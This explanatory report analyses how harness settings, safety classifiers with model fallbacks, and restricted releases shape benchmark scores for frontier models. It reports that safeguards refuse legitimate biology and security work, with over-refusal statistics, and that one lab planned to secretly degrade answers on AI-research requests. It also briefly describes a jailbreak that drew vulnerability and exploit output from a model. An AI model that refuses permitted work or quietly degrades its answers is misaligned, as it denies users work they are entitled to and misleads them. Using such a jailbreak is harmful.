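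Part of this interaction comes from the ceiling at 100%. In the adapter, the low-effort score is already so high that more effort can add at most two points. On harder games, effort might matter in both harnesses. The differences within the adapter column are also too small to interpret. One game is worth 1.8 points, so the six scores span less than two games, and ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average.

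In the Standard harness, by contrast, the extra reasoning seems to have partly replaced the missing memory. A model that has lost its earlier thoughts can work out the game again on every turn if it has enough tokens, but this is slow. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took little more than a quarter of the time.

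More effort often made the whole test cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game sooner makes fewer moves and sends fewer requests. The low-effort run in the Standard harness was an exception, costing less than the medium-effort run. Agents that get stuck early soon reach the action limit and then add no further cost. Even the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

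Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the scores differ by 17.7 points, and the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of only about 8 points even if the model got either full marks or zero on each game. Perhaps with private reasoning switched off, the model reasons in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward, whereas at low effort some of that reasoning happens in private steps and is lost. Reading the replies from both runs could test this.

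### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

The Provider Adapter results followed an argument between OpenAI and ARC Prize over an earlier model. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in a different harness.

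OpenAI's staff examined Sol's attempts and found that the model spent a long time on each move and made little progress. They traced much of this to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and a few brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. As the game went on, truncation removed the older moves too.

OpenAI then ran the games through its Responses API, its newer programming interface, with the retained reasoning and compaction settings switched on. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. It gives only a combined result for the two settings, so how much each contributed is unknown.

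The like-for-like gain is 25 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, a difference of 30.5 points, but the 7.8% comes from a different set of games, the 55 unpublished ones. For the same reason, the 38.3% does not show that Sol beats Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the unpublished games in the official harness.

It is also hard to convert a score on one set into a score on the other. The public games are materially easier according to the benchmark paper, but harder according to ARC Prize's current testing policy. Sol's two scores in the official harness are more consistent with the paper's account.

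OpenAI argued that its models should keep their reasoning during a test because it trains them that way and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. A harness that discards the reasoning puts the model in a situation OpenAI did not train it for. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard interface, without provider-specific settings, so that scores are comparable.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He accepts general API settings if the provider did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user can switch them on. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

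Chollet's rule suits anyone who wants to know what a developer can get from a model. OpenAI picked its two settings after seeing a low score, and companies that do this can end up reporting whichever configuration makes them look best. But both settings were already in its products, and neither contains any hint about the games. A custom harness that explains how to explore a puzzle grid would meet neither condition.

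The rule is less helpful for deciding which model is more intelligent, because a provider can score higher partly through better compaction. The Standard harness removes this advantage, though perhaps not equally for every provider. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, Sol was at a disadvantage against Opus 5 even in the test meant to be neutral.

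ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result under separate labels. It still holds that a future artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

### Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%

Five weeks after the dispute, OpenAI published a launch table listing ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI said in a footnote that Astra had run with two changed settings. Sol's score came from the official harness without those changes, although OpenAI had argued in July that this harness made Sol look much weaker than it was.

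News outlets repeated the comparison, including the technology site TNW, which corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so Astra's lead is 54.9 points rather than 92.1, which is still very large. The other fair comparison would need Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the unpublished games. Sol's 38.3% on the public games suggests that this score would be well above 7.8%, but doesn't show by how much.

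The 99.9% is also the highest score from six adapter runs, in line with OpenAI's practice of reporting the best score at any effort level. The 98.6% in OpenAI's draft for journalists matches the score from the adapter run at max effort.

Developers using the same model can get better or worse results than a published test score, depending on their settings and software. They can score 35.9 points higher than ARC Prize's Standard result at max effort by switching on two documented settings, provided that OpenAI released the same checkpoint that ARC Prize tested. The official test ran without features that paying customers have. Developers who expect OpenAI's 99.9% may get something closer to 62.7% if their own software discards the model's reasoning.

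Most providers support an interface modelled on OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, so developers who want to switch between models often use it for all of them. Epoch AI warns that this can reduce performance. The Chinese developer Minimax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and the common interface on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. OpenAI reported that its newer Responses API improved its models' results on SWE-bench Verified by at most 3%.

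Changing the whole harness has a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified, up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. ARC-AGI-3 is thus an extreme case. A software agent can reopen a file that is no longer in its context, but a player without tools cannot look at a deleted grid again. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and the leading commercial products to measure the best AI can do.

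### Harnesses built for particular games

A custom harness can raise a score as much as the Provider Adapter did, but a developer has to build it rather than switch it on. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, researchers at Duke University built a harness in which the model could write Python code to search its own record of past moves. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0% either way.

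*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games the builders have seen does not carry over to new ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also describes the result as 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But according to the paper, the researchers built their harnesses for three other games and had no access to the full public set at the time. If TR87, the game with the 97.1% score, was new to them too, the harness did carry over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another. Such a harness is still a poor basis for a product, because a developer could not know in advance whether it would work on the next task.

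The TR87 result also shows that the model could read the grids and use the controls, but had lacked a way to organise its observations.

Custom harnesses have since reached the top score on the public set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Tycho with a score of 100.0% at a cost of $2,986. Tycho keeps one growing conversation per game and can use a second component to write a program that models the game's rules. ARC Prize does not normally verify these entries. It has also published a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that such a score does not require intelligence.

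TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, up from a score of 30.2% without it. Its score with the harness may still be below 100%, because the benchmark also penalises wasted moves.

ARC Prize also tried Astra with code execution, in a harness called PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

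The paper predicted that providers would build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own products. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and became part of OpenAI's o1. The same has happened with memory management. The Duke researchers had to write software to deal with a full context window, but developers can now buy a general solution with the model.

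### Agent features in the app and in the API

Ordinary API developers can use both of the settings that made such a difference to Astra. They can retain reasoning by passing the previous response's identifier with each new request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also shows how to do this manually by adding everything the model returned, including its reasoning items, to the next request. Developers who do not want OpenAI to store the conversation can request the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back themselves, using an option quoted in the forum thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*.

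Compaction requires one more setting, a threshold such as the 200,000 tokens used in OpenAI's *Compaction*. The server shortens the conversation whenever it grows beyond that threshold. Developers can also compact a conversation on request with a separate command. OpenAI's *Compact conversation* uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its example model, so the feature is not limited to older versions. Compaction also works with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts or outputs.

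Developers have little control over what the compacted version contains. OpenAI encrypts it, so neither developers nor outside testers can check whether it has dropped something important. OpenAI has also deprecated the option to give instructions for the summary. With models from version 6.2 on, reusing a summary made with such instructions can cause the API to drop later reasoning items, so an old integration could lose reasoning it was supposed to keep.

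Parallel agents have also moved into the API. The software developer Simon Willison noted that, since GPT-5.6, the model can "spin up subagents for parallel, focused work". Symbolica AI had used a similar division of labour in its custom harness for ARC-AGI-3, where a main agent worked from subagents' short summaries and never interacted with the game directly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both include a built-in tool for computer use, in which a model operates a screen with mouse and keyboard.

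Codex still had better memory features than the API when Astra came out. Repeated compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier repair failed. In Codex, Astra can keep notes across several context windows and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental Codex feature in September 2026 and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks, but announced no equivalent for the API. A developer could build one from a notes file and a search tool, but would have to test whether the model used it as effectively as the Codex version.

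| Feature | In OpenAI's API | In OpenAI's own apps |
|---|---|---|
| Retained reasoning | Available, if the developer links or resends the responses | Built in |
| Compaction | Available, automatically or on request | Built in |
| Notes and search across context windows | No equivalent announced with Astra | In Codex, experimental in September 2026 |
| Parallel agents | Available since GPT-5.6 | Not compared here |
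| Computer use | Available as a tool | Built in, with a faster Codex harness since Astra's launch |
| Automatic review of risky actions | Not part of the generic test harness | In Codex and ChatGPT Work |

Standing instructions are a less visible part of the apps. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra instructions similar to some of those in Codex, including to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. A developer who sends only the task leaves these instructions out, but can easily add them because OpenAI printed them in a footnote.

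The apps' extra checks can also make an agent safer than the bare model. On OpenAI's internal test of computer use, where lower is better, Sol scored 22.0% in a generic harness and 4.3% with automatic review. Review lowered Astra's score much less, from 2.4% to 1.8%. Developers who build their own agents on Sol therefore cannot assume that those agents will be as safe as Codex.

The apps and the API also differ when OpenAI's monitoring interrupts Astra mid-task. ChatGPT or Codex may ask the user to review the action, and the user can then let the agent continue, while in the API the task stops.

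## Safeguards that refuse or reroute requests

While OpenAI's monitoring can stop an agent's task, Anthropic's safeguards can also pass the task to a weaker model. Some of the scores testers published for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, therefore include answers from Claude Opus 4.8. On one set of science questions, counting only Fable 5's own answers lowers its result from 93% to 56%.

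### One request through Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, the public version, to screen every request. Anthropic named three areas in its launch post: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a copy of a model on its answers). *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the system card described a fourth, the development of advanced language models.

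Suppose a biologist asks Fable 5 how a virus escapes the immune system, and the classifier flags the question. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead. A notice tells the user about the switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged question stays in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

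A developer who sends the same question through the API gets no answer by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns an empty response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually the category of the suspected danger. This is technically a successful response, not an error, so the developer's own code must catch it, as Heloir Yan warns in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

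Developers who want an answer anyway must enable a fallback to another model. They can let Anthropic choose the model or name up to three themselves. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was sending flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5 and requests for offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. For some categories it recommends no fallback, and the refusal stands. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, including those in biology, so a developer may pay for both the refused request and the fallback's answer.

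### A flag in the middle of an agent's task

A flag on a single question affects one answer, but an agent may send a hundred requests during one task, and the classifiers check each of them, including the files and search results the model has read. If each request had an independent 0.5% chance of triggering a flag, a task with 100 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one flag. In practice, flags cluster in certain subjects, so fewer tasks are affected than this calculation predicts, but those tasks may trigger several flags each.

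LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on all its biology benchmarks the day the model was released in September 2026. In 10,552 runs, it found two patterns of refusal. On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost immediately, so the classifier had probably reacted to the question itself. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. Something in the data or the analysis, rather than the task description, had triggered the classifier in these later refusals. In 40% of them, the model had opened a file in a format common for single-cell data.

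If a safeguard refuses a request partway through a task and there is no fallback model, the task ends and a benchmark's grader counts it as a failure, however good the earlier steps were. If there is a fallback, a weaker model takes over without everything the first model had worked out. For example, when a refusal interrupts a streamed answer, Anthropic passes on the text written so far but not the private reasoning. The API also sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so one flag at step 5 of a 50-step task can leave the remaining steps to that model.

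In Anthropic's own tests on Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through, according to Digital Applied (2026), which took the figure from the system card. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, because ordinary sessions include many short conversations on harmless subjects.

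The harness affects how often refusals happen. On SpatialBench-Verified, one of LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity, so neither harness is generally better at avoiding refusals. LatchBio doesn't explain the difference, but a harness's own instructions can trigger a classifier. For example, Anthropic's distillation safeguard may refuse a prompt that asks the model to keep a running log of its reasoning, a common way to help an agent remember earlier steps.

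### How testers score a refusal

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the safeguards divert a share f of them to the fallback model. The main model handles (1 − f)N tasks and solves a share a of those. The fallback handles fN tasks and solves a share b. Together they solve (1 − f)Na + fNb tasks, and dividing by N gives the blended score:

blended score = (1 − f)a + fb

A tester who counts every refusal as a failure reports (1 − f)a, which leaves out fb, the share of all tasks that the fallback solved. A tester who drops the refused tasks reports a. The fallback's success rate, b, covers only the tasks it receives, which may be much harder or easier than the rest.

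Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic work, scored Fable 5 both with the fallback's answers included and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% the first way and 55.56% the second, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch. Counting refusals as failures lowered its rank from second to 94th. The fallback's correct answers therefore accounted for 37.6 points of the higher score.

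These two numbers also put the share of questions the safeguards diverted between 37.6% and 44.4%, because Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of all questions and Fable 5 correctly answered 55.6%. Opus 4.8 must then have got at least 85% of the diverted questions right, and Fable 5 at least 89% of the rest. A student who uses the app would hardly notice the loss in accuracy, but a developer who forgets to enable the fallback would get no answer to about two questions in five.

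Fallback answers raised the overall Vals Index by only 0.22 points, from 74.92% to 75.14%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that refusals mainly affected four benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, and two broad tests of academic knowledge, MMLU Pro and MMMU. An average over many subjects can therefore hide a failure rate high enough to make the model useless to a chemist.

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with Anthropic's support before the launch and reported only blended scores. The model scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest of any model at the time, with fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8, with fallbacks on 9% of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

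The fallback probably made little difference to that result. If Opus 4.8 got 46% of the diverted questions right, about its score on the whole exam, it contributed 4.1 points, and Fable 5 answered 53.7% of the remaining questions correctly. Counting the diverted questions as failures would then lower Fable 5's score to about 49%, still above Opus 4.8's.

Refusing a small share of tasks can change which model leads a close comparison. The software company Tessl compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 917 scenarios that both models completed, and Fable 5 led 92.9 to 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 scenarios that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Giving Fable 5 zero for those would lower its average to 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then lead unless it had done very badly on the 26.

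Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also reports that a fallback helped in 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 195 of 262 on SRE Bench, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallbacks. These counts make it possible to calculate all three quantities in the formula.

| Test and model | Share diverted (f) | Main model's success on the rest (a) | Success on diverted tasks (b) | Blended score | Refusals as failures |
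|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 38–44% | 89–100% | 85–100% | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 86.5% | 69.6% | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 74.4% | 41.8% | 16.4% | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 solved 41.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and neither published score is close to that. Its success rate on the diverted tasks might have been lower, because tasks that trigger a security filter may also be harder. Some legal tasks also triggered refusals, and counting these as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on Legal Research Bench from 55.29% to 54.33%.

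These calculations require testers to see when a safeguard intervened. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to hide its interventions on a narrow set of requests about developing advanced AI models. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explained that Fable 5 would still handle these requests but less effectively, for instance because Anthropic would modify the prompt without telling the user. This would have made Fable 5 look worse at AI research than it was. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

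### The Agents' Last Exam figures

Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long professional tasks, such as laying out a circuit board or extracting data from a company's annual report. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, where flagged requests automatically went to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

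The Batch reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks it did alone and 17.6% on those in which Opus 4.8 took over, with a composite of 22.0%. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the same composite, but the three pass rates don't fit the reported share of refusals. If Opus 4.8 took over in 35% of tasks, the composite would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. For a composite of 22.0%, that share would have to be about 15%.

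The size of the public test set, 152 tasks, helps explain this. Only one split of those tasks gives both 22.8% and 17.6%: 23 passes out of the 101 tasks that Fable 5 did alone, and 9 out of the 51 diverted to Opus 4.8. That makes the diverted share 33.6%, close to the reported 35%. GPT-5.5's pass rate of 23.8%, which The Batch compares with Fable 5's 22.8%, also fits, because it equals 24 of the same 101 tasks.

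The composite score of 22.0% doesn't match the results for the two groups, which add up to 32 passes out of 152, or 21.1%. A score of 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 passes. Half a pass can only come from averaging repeated runs, and Sun and colleagues did repeat some of their runs. Most likely, the composite averages more than one run and the group results come from a single run, but the evaluators have not confirmed this.

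Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that were not diverted and 17.6% of those that were, but this 5.2-point gap is not a reliable estimate of the effect of diversion. The two groups contain different tasks, and nine passes out of 51 is too small a sample for such a precise estimate. GPT-5.5's results provide a rough check on whether the diverted tasks were harder. It passed 24.0% of all 152 tasks, which implies about 24.5% of the 51 diverted ones, so those tasks were no harder for it than the rest. If Fable 5 had passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, it would have gained two or three more passes, raising its overall score by about 1.7 points to 22.8%, still slightly behind GPT-5.5.

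Agents have improved quickly on this benchmark since then. On version 1.1, which has 122 public tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Comparing a blended score with one that treats refusals as failures shows how much the fallback contributes. It doesn't show how much the safeguards cost, because that depends on what the stronger model would have done with the diverted tasks. If it would have solved a share u of them, its score without safeguards would be (1 − f)a + fu. Subtracting the blended score leaves

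loss from safeguards, with a fallback = f(u − b)

Without a fallback, the loss is fu.

Outsiders usually cannot measure u, but Anthropic can, because its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific work taken from researchers' own projects, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the 0.7-point difference to tasks in which Fable 5.2's safeguards intervened.

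A difference this small could mean that the safeguards rarely intervened, or that the fallback did nearly as well. If the safeguards diverted 5% of tasks, Mythos 5.2 must have been 14 points better than the fallback on those tasks. If they diverted 20%, it was only 3.5 points better. Anthropic's comparison doesn't give the share of tasks diverted. Anthropic also presumably ran it with a fallback enabled, as it did in its tests of Fable 5. A developer without a fallback would lose more. If the safeguards blocked 5% of tasks and the model would otherwise have succeeded on 75% of them, the loss would be 3.75 points.

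The 0.7 points also apply only to this benchmark. The safeguards should matter most for finding known software vulnerabilities and designing proteins. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on the first and 85.1% on the second, but it reports no scores for Fable 5.2 on either. A developer with ordinary access cannot tell from these results how the public model would perform.

Outside results do not always agree with Anthropic's. Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.1 at 40.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Anthropic gives 52.6%. The 12.6-point gap could arise if one tester counted refusals as failures and the other passed them to a fallback. However, refusals cannot explain all the differences between the two lists, because Opus 5.5 scores higher in Snorkel AI's list (63.3%) than in Anthropic's (58.7%). The testers may also have used different harnesses or versions of the benchmark.

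### Changes to the classifiers after a test

Anthropic can retune a classifier at any time without changing the model's name, and a published score may then no longer describe the product. Fable 5 had a new cybersecurity classifier when it returned to the market after a suspension. The recruitment and data company Mercor repeated its tests and reported the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

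| Mercor's test of Fable 5 | June release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, connecting software systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, diagnosing faults from monitoring data | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Fable 5's average score across the two parts of APEX-SWE fell from about 65.5% to 54.8% after its re-release. Opus 4.8, which handled flagged requests in its place, scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 lost about half of its lead. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Fable 5 did almost as well as before on the professional tasks, solving 243 of 480 compared with 246. This supports Mercor's explanation, because a generally weaker checkpoint would probably have done worse on those tasks too. Counts of the diverted tasks before and after the re-release would be stronger evidence.

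Later changes were meant to make the safeguards intervene less often. Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August. It claimed that Fable 5.1 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session (Kelly, *Claude Fable 5.1*), and that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 (TecAdmin, 2026).

The score gain from such a reduction depends on how often the safeguards intervened before. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they diverted 8.6% of Fable 5.1's tasks, which a 55% reduction would lower to 3.9%. If the stronger model solved the tasks that were no longer diverted as often as it solved the rest, a developer with a fallback would gain about 0.8 points and one without a fallback about 4.1. These estimates are rough because Anthropic's claim concerns requests rather than whole tasks, and Fable 5.2 is also a better model.

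### Preventing misuse and blocking legitimate work

Anthropic argues that the safeguards are needed because a model as capable as Fable 5 could help users carry out large-scale cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A false alarm usually means a customer gets a weaker answer, while a missed request could contribute to many deaths. If both estimates are right, it makes sense to accept many false alarms to prevent one such miss. Anthropic describes the filters as intentionally broad and advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development. Without the filters, the company might not have offered the public a model of this class. It had previously released such models only to selected partners.

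Safeguards can block legitimate work because researchers and attackers can send the same request. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks about antimicrobial resistance or how pathogens adapt to their hosts, which are subjects of both medicine and weapons research. It also refused to interpret how genetic variants affect a patient's response to drugs, where the danger is much less obvious. On TxBench-PP, a therapeutics benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. It never refused work on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and rarely refused to write data-processing code.

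Anthropic still counts biology among the areas with the lowest false-positive rates. This can be consistent with LatchBio's results if Anthropic considers it correct to block a question about pathogens even when a legitimate laboratory sent it. LatchBio also tested only biology tasks, while Anthropic sees all of its customers' requests. The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a false positive, and more tests of the same kind would not settle that.

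In cybersecurity, the evidence varies with the task. Endor Labs, a software security company, gave Fable 5 200 security-related coding tasks at its launch and recorded no blocks. If the tasks were independent, the usual statistical rule puts the true block rate at no more than about 1.5%. Vals AI reported a rate of nearly 100% for biology and cybersecurity questions, perhaps because questions about how an attack works are more likely to trigger a classifier than requests to write secure code. Endor Labs' result also predates the stricter classifier that Mercor tested.

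Companies that defend computer systems complain about OpenAI's models too. Cerbos' *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol authorization refusals* mentions a blocked defensive audit in Claude Code and interrupted defensive work in Codex. It also cites a finding that refusals increased when users said they had permission. If that finding is right, honest users can't avoid refusals by explaining themselves in the prompt, and labs need another way to check who they are.

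OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI acknowledges the models' tighter safeguards restrict some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing. The API stopped the original Astra's flagged tasks, so each one counted as a failure unless the developer had built a fallback. TecAdmin's survey of the November releases describes no classifier or fallback for Gemini 4, though it notes that Google gave cyber defenders a preview of Carbon before general release. A tester cannot calculate f for Gemini without a record of refusals like the one in Anthropic's API.

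## Staged release and access for vetted customers

Customers may also be unable to use the model behind a published score because the laboratory has not yet released it to them. Laboratories often put a new model in their own app before offering it to developers through the API, or give it to selected organisations before everyone else. Some sell the full model only to approved users and offer the public a limited version. For customers who have to wait, the gap is the difference between the new model's score and the score of the best model they can already use.

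In early June 2026, approved organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 69% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models turn known software faults into working attacks. Anthropic's other customers could use Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 40%, according to The Decoder.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published the model's results in software repair, mathematics, web research and computer use, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was the company's first for a model the public could not buy.

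Outside organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing faults in widely used software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software took part. Access cost $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million tokens returned.

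Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security. Split evenly among about fifty organisations, the credits would come to $2 million each, enough for 16 billion output tokens. So at first, customers' main obstacle was getting approval rather than paying.

The terms also limited partners to cybersecurity work. A partner bank could use Mythos Preview to search its payment software for faults, but not to answer research questions or solve mathematical problems. Many of the published scores therefore measured performance on tasks for which Anthropic did not let any customer use the model.

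Anthropic said it withheld the model because the model was skilled at attacking software. In tests, it had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company decided to let defenders use these abilities first. It noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require this, so an outsider could not have predicted the decision by reading the policy.

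Anthropic wrote that it had made the decision "largely" because of these capabilities, so it may have had other reasons. A shortage of computing capacity may have been one, but this is an inference from indirect evidence, and Anthropic did not mention capacity in its account of the decision. Mythos Preview cost about three times as much per token as Mythos 5.2 did in November, which suggests that it was expensive to run. When the public version, Fable 5, returned to the market in July, many subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. But a company short of capacity does not need to restrict its customers to cybersecurity, because it can charge high prices or limit usage instead.

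### The wait for a public version

In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to its restricted cybersecurity AI program, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The first fifty were mostly American. The new group included NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and Samsung, according to Bug.hr's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*, which cites the Financial Times.

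At that time Anthropic still said that a public release would need safeguards that no company had yet developed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that about a week later, on 9 June, the company released Fable 5, its first model of this class for general users. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, which may explain how it was ready so quickly.

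General users had waited 63 days since the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and 105 days since Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February. They also got a different model, and Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Approved partners moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably verify its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone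 but kept its other models on sale.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the test with other models, many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. But the results come from the company whose product was off the market, and the government may have worried that a similar technique would unlock more dangerous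 abilities.

Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases, because probably no provider can prevent every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that chief executive Dario Amodei resisted.

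Vetted American customers regained access first. In a letter dated 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove reports that these were over 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos before the order. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore returned first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it.

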